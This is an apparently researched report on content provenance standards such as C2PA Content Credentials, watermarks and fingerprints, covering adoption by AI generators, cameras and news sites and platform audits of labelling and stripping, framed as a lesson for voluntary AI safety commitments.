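# Voluntary content provenance standards: when they succeed, when they stall, and what this says about frontier AI safety commitments

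## Content Credentials, watermarks and the coalitions behind them

Content provenance is information about where a picture, video, sound recording or text came from and how people or software changed it. Since 2019 a group of technology and media companies has tried to keep that information with the file, so that someone looking at an image can find out whether a camera took it or an AI model made it. They rely mainly on Content Credentials, a signed record that software attaches to a file. Many also use invisible watermarks, which are faint signals in the pixels or sound that a detector can pick up. No law required Content Credentials when the work began. The companies wrote a standard through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), let everyone use it for free, and promised, with varying firmness, to adopt it.

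Provenance is a useful case for judging what voluntary promises in the AI industry are worth. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the committee that runs C2PA, and all five have also made voluntary promises about severe risks from their most capable AI models. Outsiders find those safety promises hard to check, but anyone can test in an afternoon whether an image keeps its credentials after being uploaded to Instagram.

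### From an AI generator to a phone screen

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a photograph of a flooded railway station. If the generator supports Content Credentials, its software records that the file is new, adds a statement that AI made it, logs the tool and the time, signs all of this and embeds it in the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) sets out this routine.

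The signed package, called the manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are single statements about the file. The standard defines 20 of them and lets others add their own, but only two are compulsory. One lists the actions that the software performed, such as "created" or "edited". For the flooded station, it would contain "created" and a field that identifies an AI system as the source. The other is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to this exact file with a cryptographic hash, a short number that software computes from the file's bytes. Changing any byte gives a different number. The claim gathers the assertions, and the generator signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in an X.509 certificate, the same kind of electronic identity document that a web browser checks before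 it opens a secure connection.

If the user later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest and records the old file as an "ingredient", so a history builds up. That history can have gaps, because if someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the crop isn't recorded. If the cropped file is then edited in a supporting program, whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the crop as well, according to C2PA's explainer.

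The generator may also add a watermark, a term that covers two different uses. Google's SynthID, which other companies now also use, marks content as AI output, so a detector only needs to find the signal. The kind of watermark C2PA describes instead carries an identifier, which someone reading the watermark can use to request the stored copy of the manifest from an online repository. This works only if somebody kept a copy and the reader can find the right repository. C2PA runs no central repository, and in September 2025 its technical group was still discussing how software should locate individual repositories.

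Social media platforms usually show smaller, recompressed versions of an uploaded file, made for different screens. The station looks the same to a viewer, but the bytes have changed, so the hash no longer matches, and the platform's software often drops the manifest altogether. C2PA's technical paper describes this as routine. The platform can read the manifest before recompression and record its contents, write a new manifest that lists the resizing and names the original as the parent, run a watermark detector, or do none of these.

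A label appears on the phone only if the platform reads one of these signals and chooses to tell viewers. Someone who sees the flooded station without a label cannot tell whether the generator added no mark, the platform removed the mark, the platform read it but did not show a label, or the station really flooded.

### What each method survives

Manifests expose changes very well, but they are easily lost, even by taking a screenshot. Watermarks can survive a screenshot or a re-recording, but they hold little data, and a determined person can sometimes remove or fake them. C2PA adds fingerprinting as a fallback. Software computes a compact value from the picture or sound itself, stores it next to the manifest, and later compares it with the value of a copy found in circulation. Fingerprints also work on old archives because nothing has to be added to the content beforehand, but the matching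 is approximate. C2PA calls the combination of manifests, watermarks and fingerprints "Durable Content Credentials".

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), who work for the C2PA member Original Pictures Technologies, published some of the more useful data on how durable the combination is in practice in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They altered images, audio and video in ordinary ways, such as compression, resizing and cropping, and also subjected the fingerprints to deliberate attacks. Among the image copies on which they ran both methods, a watermark or a fingerprint led back to the source for 69%. They tested only openly available methods, so the figure doesn't directly measure the durability of SynthID or other proprietary systems.

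False matches matter as much as misses, because a false match attaches someone else's history to a picture. For fingerprints, the risk grows with the size of the registry. If a registry holds ten million items and each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match, each lookup produces about one false match on average. At that false-match rate, the best fingerprint method in the benchmark recognised 75.5% of altered images, and the best one whose licence allows commercial use recognised 65.0%. Watermark detectors also make this kind of error. The standard detector for TrustMark, an open watermarking system, reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none, depending on the variant. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that a verifier test for the specific message it expects to find, which prevents much of the problem but only works when the verifier knows which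 message to expect.

The methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark shifted one open fingerprint, the ISCC code, past its matching threshold for 62.0% of images. A company that takes the fingerprint before adding the watermark may therefore fail to recognise its own files.

Inconsistent use of the word "watermarking" makes all this harder to discuss. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 49 bills, laws and official documents from the United States and the European Union and found the word used in several incompatible senses. Sometimes it meant an invisible signal in the content, sometimes visible marks as well, and sometimes any method, including metadata. A company that pledges to "watermark" its images could therefore claim to have kept that promise with an invisible signal that survives a screenshot, a manifest that does not, or a small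 corner logo like the ghost icon Snapchat puts on its AI images.

### What a credential proves

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed a particular record and that nobody has changed the record or the file since. It does not show that the content is true, because a photographer can stage a scene and take a credentialed picture of it. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". The core standard covers what products did, such as a camera taking a picture, but not who made the picture. Other groups write extensions for personal and organisational identity.

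C2PA's public checking tool gives one of three main results. "Valid" means that the record is intact. "Trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on C2PA's list of approved signers. Anyone with some technical skill can create a certificate and sign a file with it, so a forger's file can come out as valid without being trusted. The third result is that the tool finds no Content Credentials, either because the file was made without a tool that supports them or because the record was later stripped.

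C2PA has given two rather different answers on how to treat media without Content Credentials. In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust such media, and advises people not to assume anything from the absence of credentials alone. In its 2026 deployment guidance, it tells organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". Kaye and Dixon had already warned, in *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA*, that missing metadata can itself count against a piece of content.

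The explainer's view is the stronger one, at least while credentials are rare. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 2% of genuine news photographs reach viewers with credentials and that no fakes do. A missing credential is then 1.02 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine picture, which should not change anyone's mind. If the share of genuine photographs with credentials were 90%, a missing one would be ten times as likely for a fake, and suspicion would be reasonable. Likewise, a missing AI mark is evidence of a real photograph only to the extent that AI images normally carry one and keep it. How much a viewer can learn from the system therefore depends on how widely companies have adopted it, which is why adoption is worth measuring carefully.

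### How the coalitions formed

Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019, together with The New York Times and Twitter. Adobe still runs the initiative, which promotes provenance, recruits supporters and maintains free software for developers. Around the same time, Microsoft and the BBC were building Project Origin, which aimed more narrowly at tracking and certifying news content.

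Two overlapping efforts risked producing two incompatible formats. On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a photo authentication company, founded C2PA. C2PA (2021) gave disinformation and online content fraud as the reason. According to its *About* page, C2PA brought the two efforts together to work only on technical standards. It released a draft specification in September 2021 and the first full version in January 2022.

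The large AI developers and platforms came later, most of them in 2024. C2PA's *News* page shows Twitter joining in May 2021, Sony in March 2022 and the advertising group Publicis in June 2023. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon took steering committee seats between February and September 2024. TikTok, already a lower-level member, joined the committee in July 2026.

Some companies have also moved to lower membership tiers, with less publicity. When Amazon joined, C2PA (2024) published a list of steering committee members that still included Intel but no longer included Arm. By November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* page listed Arm one tier below the steering committee and Intel in the lowest, free tier. The free tier also includes an entry named "X", presumably the former Twitter. Apple is not listed.

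### Who runs the standard, and whom it trusts

C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit affiliate of the Linux Foundation that provides a legal structure for companies to write standards together. It has three kinds of member. According to its introductory slides (C2PA, 2025), a steering seat costs $27,000 and is by invitation only, while general membership costs $5,000, with a cheaper tier for non-profits. Contributor membership is free and open to all. The steering committee, which had 11 members in November 2026, governs the organisation and approves its working groups. A technical working group, open to every member, drafts the specification by consensus. This arrangement is fairly ordinary for an industry standard, and it means that the companies whose products the standard describes also decide its requirements.

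The committee's most important tool is probably the trust list. A signature is useful only if readers have reason to trust the signer, and nobody can know every camera maker and AI company. C2PA therefore keeps a list of certification authorities, organisations that check applicants and issue certificates to them. Software that checks a signed file traces its certificate to the authority that issued it and looks for that authority on the list. A parallel list covers time-stamping services, which confirm when a signature was made, so that a file signed in 2026 can still pass after its certificate has expired.

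In its early years, C2PA used an interim list of certificates, while software companies implemented its specification as they chose. Scott Perry, a consultant who helped design the later conformance program, said in a talk summarised in Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) that "you can't control the use of the specification". C2PA launched the program on 4 June 2025 to address this problem. It covers products that write Content Credentials, products that read them, and certification authorities. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Certificates on that list work until they expire, but checking software must distinguish them from certificates issued under the new program, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page.

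Participation is voluntary, and C2PA's *FAQs* confirm that a company may implement the specification without joining C2PA or paying a licence fee. But only products that pass the program can get a signing certificate from an authority on the official list. About the only penalty C2PA has for companies that stay out is a mild one. They can still write manifests, but conforming software will not report them as trusted on the basis of that list.

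C2PA calls passing its conformance program an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the program with the certification of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Perry was more modest a few weeks before the launch. He said the first phase would rely on companies' own assertions because "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", with independent checks to follow later. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* guide, applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents covering details such as how they store their keys, and answer questions from the program's staff. Products receive one of two assurance levels, which is recorded in their certificates. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher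 level. As described, this process provides more assurance than a company's word alone but much less than a laboratory test. Security flaws have still been found in provenance products.

The program also examines products rather than companies, so a pass for a firm's image generator does not require the same firm's social network to keep any manifests.

### Standards, codes and mandates

C2PA's specification is a voluntary standard, meaning a published set of technical rules that anyone may choose to follow. A code of practice is more demanding. Organisations sign a list of commitments, often drafted with a public authority, and signing may help a company show that it meets a legal duty, as with the EU's transparency code for AI-generated content. A mandate is a legal duty with a penalty attached, such as Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks on AI output. Companies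 can also make a public promise, as leading AI developers did at the White House in July 2023.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content but doesn't prescribe a method, so a company may well use the voluntary standard to comply. An increase in marked files would then no longer show that voluntary adoption works, because some of the companies would be marking files to obey the law.

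### Five stages of adoption

"Adoption" can refer to at least five different things, and companies naturally prefer to advertise whichever looks best. They need separate counts.

| Stage | Who acts | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Any organisation | A name on a membership list |
| Marking files | Generators, camera makers, editing software, newsrooms | A manifest or watermark in files fresh from the product, without the user having to switch it on |
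| Passing conformance tests | Makers of products that write or read credentials | An entry on C2PA's list of conforming products |
| Preserving the mark | Platforms and anyone else who re-encodes files | A mark that is still readable after upload and download |
| Displaying a label | Platforms | A notice that an ordinary viewer sees |

A company can reach one stage without reaching another. It can mark every image its generator produces without joining C2PA, or sit on C2PA's steering committee while running a platform that strips manifests.

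Joining is the easiest stage to count but the least informative, because it is free for contributors and commits nobody to marking, keeping or showing anything. The November 2026 list has 11 steering members, 37 general members and several hundred contributors, including the New York Times, Bank of America and Pyrmont Brewery. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which also admits individuals, is bigger still. Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) reported more than 3,700 members. The initiative later passed 5,000, and its *5,000 members* post described real-world adoption across devices, platforms and services as a goal still ahead.

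Membership figures can end up being reported as usage figures. In February 2026, C2PA stated in a summary on its news page that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications of Content Credentials". In the full announcement, C2PA (2026) makes a weaker claim, that thousands of organisations "implement and contribute to the development of" the standard, which could include members that have only attended a meeting. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the conformance program. The figures could all be correct, since a company may use the standard without going through the program, which was less than a year old, and over 120 more companies had expressed interest in it. But only the conformance figure comes with a list of products that outsiders can look up.

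When TikTok joined the steering committee, C2PA (2026) announced that the platform had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. Labels are the stage of the process that viewers notice, but this total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators applied themselves, so the standard's contribution cannot be determined from it.

Preserving and displaying are the two stages that people most often confuse. A platform can read an image's manifest on arrival, show a label, and delete the manifest. Its own viewers still see the label, but if someone downloads the image and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that generators mark 80% of AI images, and that each platform labels 60% of the marked images it receives and preserves the mark in 30% of them. If these rates are independent,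 48% of AI images carry a label on the first platform and about 14% (80% × 30% × 60%) carry one on the second. As long as platforms discard most marks, even a generator that marks everything will have little effect beyond the first upload.

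## Measuring how many generators, cameras and newsrooms mark their content

How common marking appears depends mostly on what is counted. An assessor can count products, companies, files produced or files in circulation, and the results differ widely. In 2025 about four in ten popular AI image generators marked their output. By May 2026 Google alone had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. In November 2026 roughly one in 200 lead pictures on news sites carried Content Credentials.

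The best measure depends on the concern. For deliberate deception, the share of products that mark their output matters most, because a forger needs only one good generator that adds no mark. The share of newly generated files that are marked gives the odds that a typical AI image had a mark when it was made. Someone who sees an image online needs the share of circulating files that still have marks, which is lower because some files lose their marks after they are made. Counting companies is the least useful measure, because the same company often marks files in one product and not in another.

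### Fifty image generators before the EU mandate

The most useful count by product comes from Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They tried to select 50 of the most used image generators, with search rankings as a stand-in for use. Ten were systems whose owners run their own AI model, found through a Google search for "AI image generation". Thirty more came from the top results for that phrase in Google and Apple's App Store, and mostly ran on other companies' models. The last ten were five of the most downloaded image models and five trending apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

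They made at least two images with each system on its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They then read each provider's documentation and any public code, extracted the images' metadata, and ran C2PA's checking tool. They also ran the only two invisible-watermark detectors they could find, one from Google and an open-source one that detects watermarks from the model developers Stability AI and Black Forest Labs.

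Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) added some machine-readable mark. The abstract's description of this as "adequate" watermarking is generous. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, leaving 14 systems (28%) that marked all of them. Six relied on ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit or delete, and Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that most of the techniques would meet the robustness requirement in Article 50. Only five systems used Content Credentials: ChatGPT, Adobe Firefly, Runway, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat.

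The paper contains two figures for visible deepfake labels, 8% in the abstract and 18% in the body. According to the results table, nine systems (18%) could put a visible notice on the image, but in five of them the user could avoid it by unticking a box or paying for a subscription. Only four (8%) applied it automatically. The lower figure is the better measure of protection, since someone making a deepfake would presumably avoid the notice where possible. All nine used the same notice for everything, without singling out deepfakes.

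Eight of the ten companies running their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Images from apps built on a developer's model often lacked that developer's mark. Stability AI watermarked images from its own DreamStudio, but the researchers detected no mark on images from two Stability AI models they ran through Hugging Face. Leonardo.Ai appears in the sample twice. Images from its own model had no mark, but some it made with a Black Forest Labs model had a watermark. A count by company would have to list both firms as both marking and not marking their images.

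The true share of systems that mark their content is probably a little higher than 38%. The researchers could not check for watermarks that only the provider can detect, and a few systems had no download button, so saving the image another way may have removed the metadata. The sample also gives the same weight to ChatGPT as to an obscure app that ranks well in a search.

Article 50 began to apply in August 2026, so the study describes what companies did before the EU required marking. More generators have since added Content Credentials. By early December 2026, at least 29 generation services attached them, including Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese video generator Kling, and 16 of the 29 had started since April. This count can't be compared with the 38% because it leaves out services that don't attach credentials, so it can't show what share of all services do.

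### A hundred billion marked files

SynthID had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. The total a year earlier was about 10 billion items, as the marketing news site PPC Land recounts, and Richardson, in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, gave a figure of 20 billion in between. About nine-tenths of everything SynthID had marked was therefore less than a year old, and Google was adding nearly 250 million items a day on average. (The growth rate is approximate, because Google's early totals lumped all content together and the latest one counts audio separately.)

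Most AI images could carry a mark even if only 38% of generators add one, provided a few firms make most of the images. Suppose, for illustration, that the eight companies that marked output from their own models produced 90% of all AI images, and that the other 42 systems in the study produced equal shares of the remaining 10%. Eleven of those 42 added marks, which would account for another 2.6% of all images. About 93% of images would then be marked when generated, but a forger could still use any of the 31 systems (62%) that added no mark.

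Google's announcement gives no total for AI images across the industry, or for images that its own tools made without a watermark, so the 100 billion figure can't show what share of AI content is watermarked. It also counts files when they are created, including all the drafts that users threw away. The share may well be high and rising. Google reports that OpenAI, the Korean company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs are adopting SynthID, and that Nvidia uses it for video from its Cosmos models.

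Outsiders cannot audit Google's number either. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a paper about marks in AI-written text, notes that even Article 50 does not require an independent audit of vendors. The order of magnitude is believable for a company of its size, but converting the number into a percentage would be a mistake.

### Cameras and phones

Genuine photographs need a mark from the camera. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By 2026, Sony, Leica and Canon had added signing to at least 19 models between them. Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025, was the first camcorder to sign its footage. Most of these are expensive professional models, and in 2026 no dedicated camera had passed C2PA's conformance tests. Sony and Canon vouch for their cameras through their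 own trust lists, which other companies' checking software does not have to accept.

Phones take far more pictures than dedicated cameras, but phone makers use "supports Content Credentials" to describe two nearly opposite policies. According to Lynch and Hanna (2025), *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, the Pixel 10 phones were the first to attach credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app. In May 2026 Google announced that it would extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials only to photos the user has edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* calls Samsung's policy "extremely misguided", on the grounds that proving a photo real is much easier than proving one fake.

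Samsung's choice to add credentials only to AI-edited images does help platforms label those edits, but it doesn't help a photographer show that an untouched photo is real. A missing credential is a reason to question a picture supposedly straight from a Pixel 10, but an untouched photo from a Galaxy S25 shouldn't have one. An assessor who counts both phones in the same category loses this difference.

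| Device | What it signs | Passed C2PA's conformance tests (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every photo from its camera app | Yes, at the higher of two levels |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Photos edited with AI | No |
| Leica M11-P | Photos | No |
| Canon EOS R1, R5 Mark II | Photos, initially for news organisations | No |
| Sony PXW-Z300 | Video | No |
| Nikon Z6III | Photos, until Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 | No |

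The number of cameras that sign their images can fall, so a count can quickly go out of date. Nikon added signing to the Z6III in August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw, found within days, that let the camera sign a composite containing a picture from a camera without credentials. Nikon then withdrew every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

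### Editing software

Adobe has the widest coverage. Photoshop, Lightroom and the video editor Premiere can all write Content Credentials. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, certain applications in its marketing software for large businesses mark qualifying AI content by default, and customers cannot disable this. Yet by mid-2026 no desktop program, including Photoshop, had passed the conformance tests of C2PA, which Adobe co-founded.

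Marking content is harder for broadcast newsrooms because footage goes through many machines before it reaches a viewer. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, 小寺 (Kodera, 2026) reported on a media provenance summit that broadcasters held in Tokyo in October 2026. He found that Premiere handled credentials but the specialised programs newsrooms use to edit reports did not, and that a station's asset managers, video servers and encoders would also need to support them. Photographs were further along, with more of those reaching broadcasters now carrying credentials.

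IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, was more optimistic about the same event, writing that vendors had shown "the tools are ready now". Kodera's account is the better guide to coverage, because a vendor can have a finished product that hardly any newsroom has installed. His to-do list for broadcasters includes measuring how many credentials survive their own workflow.

### What reaches a news page

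IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List* covers organisations that hold signing certificates, including Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. At the Tokyo summit, a Japanese broadcaster said it had used Content Credentials in production for a year, and Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism.

IPTC runs a monthly crawl called Metawatch to measure how often readers get a signed picture. On 1 July 2026 it examined 6,845 images and found 15 with a manifest, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design tool Canva two. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate and one had changed after signing.

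None of the signing certificates belongs to a camera maker. Adobe's signature may have been added after a camera's, so a few of these pictures could have started as signed photographs. Still, the largest group came from an AI company. The BBC and The New York Times helped start the standard to authenticate news, but it was appearing on news sites mainly through AI and design tools.

IPTC's *About Metawatch* describes the sample and its limitations. The crawler works from a curated list, which by November 2026 had 554 publishers in well over a hundred countries. It checks only the lead image in each of up to 20 recent articles per site, so a village paper can count as much as The New York Times. Some sites block the crawler or serve it different files from those readers get. The crawler also looks only for manifests inside the image file, so it misses those stored elsewhere and linked by a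 watermark.

Most importantly, the crawler checks only published images, so it cannot distinguish a photograph that never had credentials from one that lost them when the publisher's systems resized it. Metadata losses are plainly heavy. Photo agencies have for decades supplied the captions, credits and rights information that IPTC's older metadata standard provides for. Yet IPTC's *Metawatch* reports that in the run of 1 November 2026, only 9.9% of images carried any of this information, and 377 of 477 publishers kept none.

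This allows a very rough estimate of how many pictures originally had credentials. The November run found credentials in 0.54% of 7,350 images. If every picture started with ordinary metadata, and credentials survived at the same rate of about one in ten, then around 5% originally had them. Either assumption could be wrong, but the estimate suggests that much of the shortfall arises after the photographer has finished, and that adding more cameras that sign their pictures would not do much to fix it on its own.

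The share of images with credentials rose from 0.09% in May to 0.22% in July and 0.54% in November. The November figure amounts to about 40 images. Because the crawler takes up to 20 images per site, two publishers that started keeping credentials on every image could account for all of them. Older kinds of metadata give little reason to expect steady progress. In a 2018 survey, 8% of editorial images carried a credit or copyright notice, and 7.7% did in September 2026. Individual publishers can change course, though, as USA Today did when it went from 0% in 2019 to 95%.

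### Checking a claim against the public list

When a company announces that a product supports Content Credentials, an outsider can look up the product in the Conformance Explorer, a searchable version of C2PA's list of conforming products. The entry should match the exact product and class it as a "generator product", because a "validator product" does not add to the number of marked files. C2PA uses "generator product" for anything that writes credentials, including camera apps.

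The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Marketplace* lists implementations of all kinds and ticks those that have passed the conformance tests. Of the 29 generation services mentioned above, only six had passed: those of OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Stability AI, Runway and HeyGen, which makes AI video presenters. Company language can hide the difference between using the standard and passing the tests. RedShark News' *Canon adds C2PA compliance, rolls out firmware for nine cameras* describes Canon's system for news organisations as "C2PA-compliant", which a reader might easily take to mean that Canon had passed, although none of its cameras had.

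A product's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't mark its files, as Photoshop shows. Even for listed products, the evidence is limited. C2PA claims that the program "guarantees interoperability across products", but its first phase relied largely on companies vouching for themselves. The list also has no usage figures, so it doesn't show how many files the 54 products on it in May 2026 have signed. The remaining step is to test a product by making a file with it and running the file through a checker.

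### Counts that mislead

Counting members is the most common substitute for measuring use. The Content Authenticity Initiative's membership grew by a quarter in eight months, and it presented the increase as a sign of how fast the movement for "verifiable online transparency" was accelerating. But in May 2026 Metawatch found credentials on fewer than one in a thousand news pictures.

Announcements cause subtler errors, usually because a reporter or analyst attaches a true number to the wrong thing. The nine cameras in the RedShark headline all received new firmware, but only some of them gained signing. The same happens with dates. PetaPixel wrote that Leica and Nikon added support "back in 2022", but Leica sold its first signing camera in October 2023, and Nikon's Z6III did not gain signing until August 2025. A careful record would date adoption from when an ordinary customer could first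 produce a signed file, and would remove a product if its maker withdrew the feature.

Default settings probably distort the count most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes Content Credentials as opt-in, and few people look for an option they have never heard of. If a camera has 100,000 owners and 3% of them switch signing on, a list of supporting models gains one entry and a press release can mention 100,000 customers, but only 3,000 cameras sign pictures. In *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the Content Authenticity Initiative wrote that the Pixel 10 had put provenance "into the hands of millions of people", which is fair because that phone signs pictures by default. The same claim about a product that requires users to turn signing on would count owners who have never signed a photograph. Researchers can check the default by taking a picture with a new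 device, leaving its settings unchanged, and inspecting the file.

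## Measuring whether platforms keep the marks and show labels

Platforms now label a fair share of AI content, but unevenly, and most discard the marks that came with it. In September 2026, four large platforms labelled 36 of 59 test uploads (61%), but only about half of the 59 seem to have had a label visible without opening the post's description. About a third of the deepfakes already circulating in posts about subjects such as war and policing had a label.

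These figures come from outsiders because platforms publish little about their labelling. The EU runs a public database of large platforms' moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found no way to filter it for labels (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The same team ran the September test, and it includes all three researchers who earlier counted how many of 50 image generators mark their output.

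### How an upload audit works

An auditor posts AI-made files and records what the platform does with them. The September test followed roughly these steps:

1. Generate images and videos with several AI tools, using the same prompt. Realistic content makes the fairest test, because most platforms' rules only cover content that looks real.
2. Check which marks each file carries, using a metadata viewer, the public Content Credentials checker and any watermark detector the provider offers.
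3. Post the files from a fresh account on default settings, leaving the platform's own "made with AI" option off. Turning it on would measure the auditor's honesty.
4. Wait for automatic labels to appear. The researchers allowed 24 hours.
5. Record any label, its wording and its position, in the app and on the website. In 2025 Instagram's labels did not appear on its website at all.
6. Download the post, repeat the checks from step 2, and delete the post so that few real users see it.

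The second step needs the most care. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video to his laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. Cropping also removed it. An auditor who checks the original file and then uploads a copy from another device may blame the platform for metadata that was lost before the upload.

Watermarks are harder to confirm than metadata because often only the provider can read them. Indicator, the online publication where Mantzarlis works, reported in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (2026) that seven of the providers it examined seemed to have no public detector. Of the providers that did, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

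A complete audit would also post ordinary photographs, since a platform could score 100% by labelling everything. The labelling rates in the four audits below cover only AI-made files, so they don't measure false alarms. *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (Qué!, 2026) describes Instagram labelling real photos as AI while leaving synthetic ones unlabelled. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) found that labels on YouTube often appeared on videos that did not meet the platform's own labelling criteria.

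### Three audits before the EU mandate

Indicator published the first large audit, *Tech platforms promised to label AI content*, in October 2025. Over three weeks, its reporters published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

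When an upload audit finds no label, the platform may still have read the mark. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The audit can't distinguish this internal use from a platform ignoring the data.

The second audit, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), tested whether platforms kept the marks. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms on default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

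One video is not enough to estimate a labelling rate, but it is decent evidence about stripping, because all eight platforms removed credentials that the reporters had just confirmed were in the file. The test was tougher on Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to use Content Credentials to label only AI images, than on TikTok and LinkedIn, which had said they would use them to label AI video. The reporters could check only for the manifest. Sora videos also had an invisible watermark, which may well have survived, but OpenAI did not share the detector at the time.

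In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%). The result also depended on the device used to upload the file.

IPTC traced many of the misses to mismatches between how the AI companies stored the mark and how the platforms read it. All three companies marked images as AI-made with the same standard wording, but Meta AI wrote it into ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside C2PA manifests that followed different versions of the specification. Instagram apparently read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn read only manifests. Pinterest checked both but could read only OpenAI's simpler manifest, so it missed Google's files.

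This probably explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied. Each recognised files from two of the three companies, which gives 67% if the files were split about evenly. To recognise the third company's files, LinkedIn needed to read one more metadata field and Pinterest one more version of the manifest; a better detector would not have helped either of them much. Alternatively, the generators could have written the information in both places, as IPTC recommends.

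### Seventeen files on four platforms

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their test on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after Article 50 began to apply, although generators already on the market still had a grace period. They asked ten AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street. Three could make only an image or only a video, so there were 17 files. Fifteen had a machine-readable mark, and the two from Luma had only a visible logo.

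The researchers posted all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube. The table gives labelled uploads out of uploads made.

| Tool | Machine-readable marks | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Content Credentials, SynthID | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 7/7 |
| Grok | Content Credentials | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 | 6/7 |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | 2/2* | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 | 5/7 |
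| OpenAI | Content Credentials, SynthID on the image | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 | 4/7 |
| Adobe | Content Credentials | 2/2* | 1/2 | 0/2 | 1/1* | 4/7 |
| HappyHorse (video only) | Other metadata | 1/1* | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | 3/4 |
| Meta AI (image only) | Other metadata | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | – | 2/3 |
| Runway (image only) | Content Credentials, SynthID | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | – | 2/3 |
| Luma | None | 1/2* | 0/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 | 2/7 |
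| Kling | Other metadata | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/1 | 1/7 |
| All | | 14/17 | 10/17 | 7/17 | 5/8 | 36/59 |

*Apparently in the post description only.

The study counts an upload as labelled wherever the notice appears. Its results table marks seven of the 36 labelled uploads with an asterisk, which it uses only for Instagram and YouTube, the two platforms that put some notices solely in the description. If those seven have notices only in the description, viewers could see a label directly on 29 of the 59 uploads (49%). Instagram would fall from 14 of 17 to eight, behind TikTok's ten.

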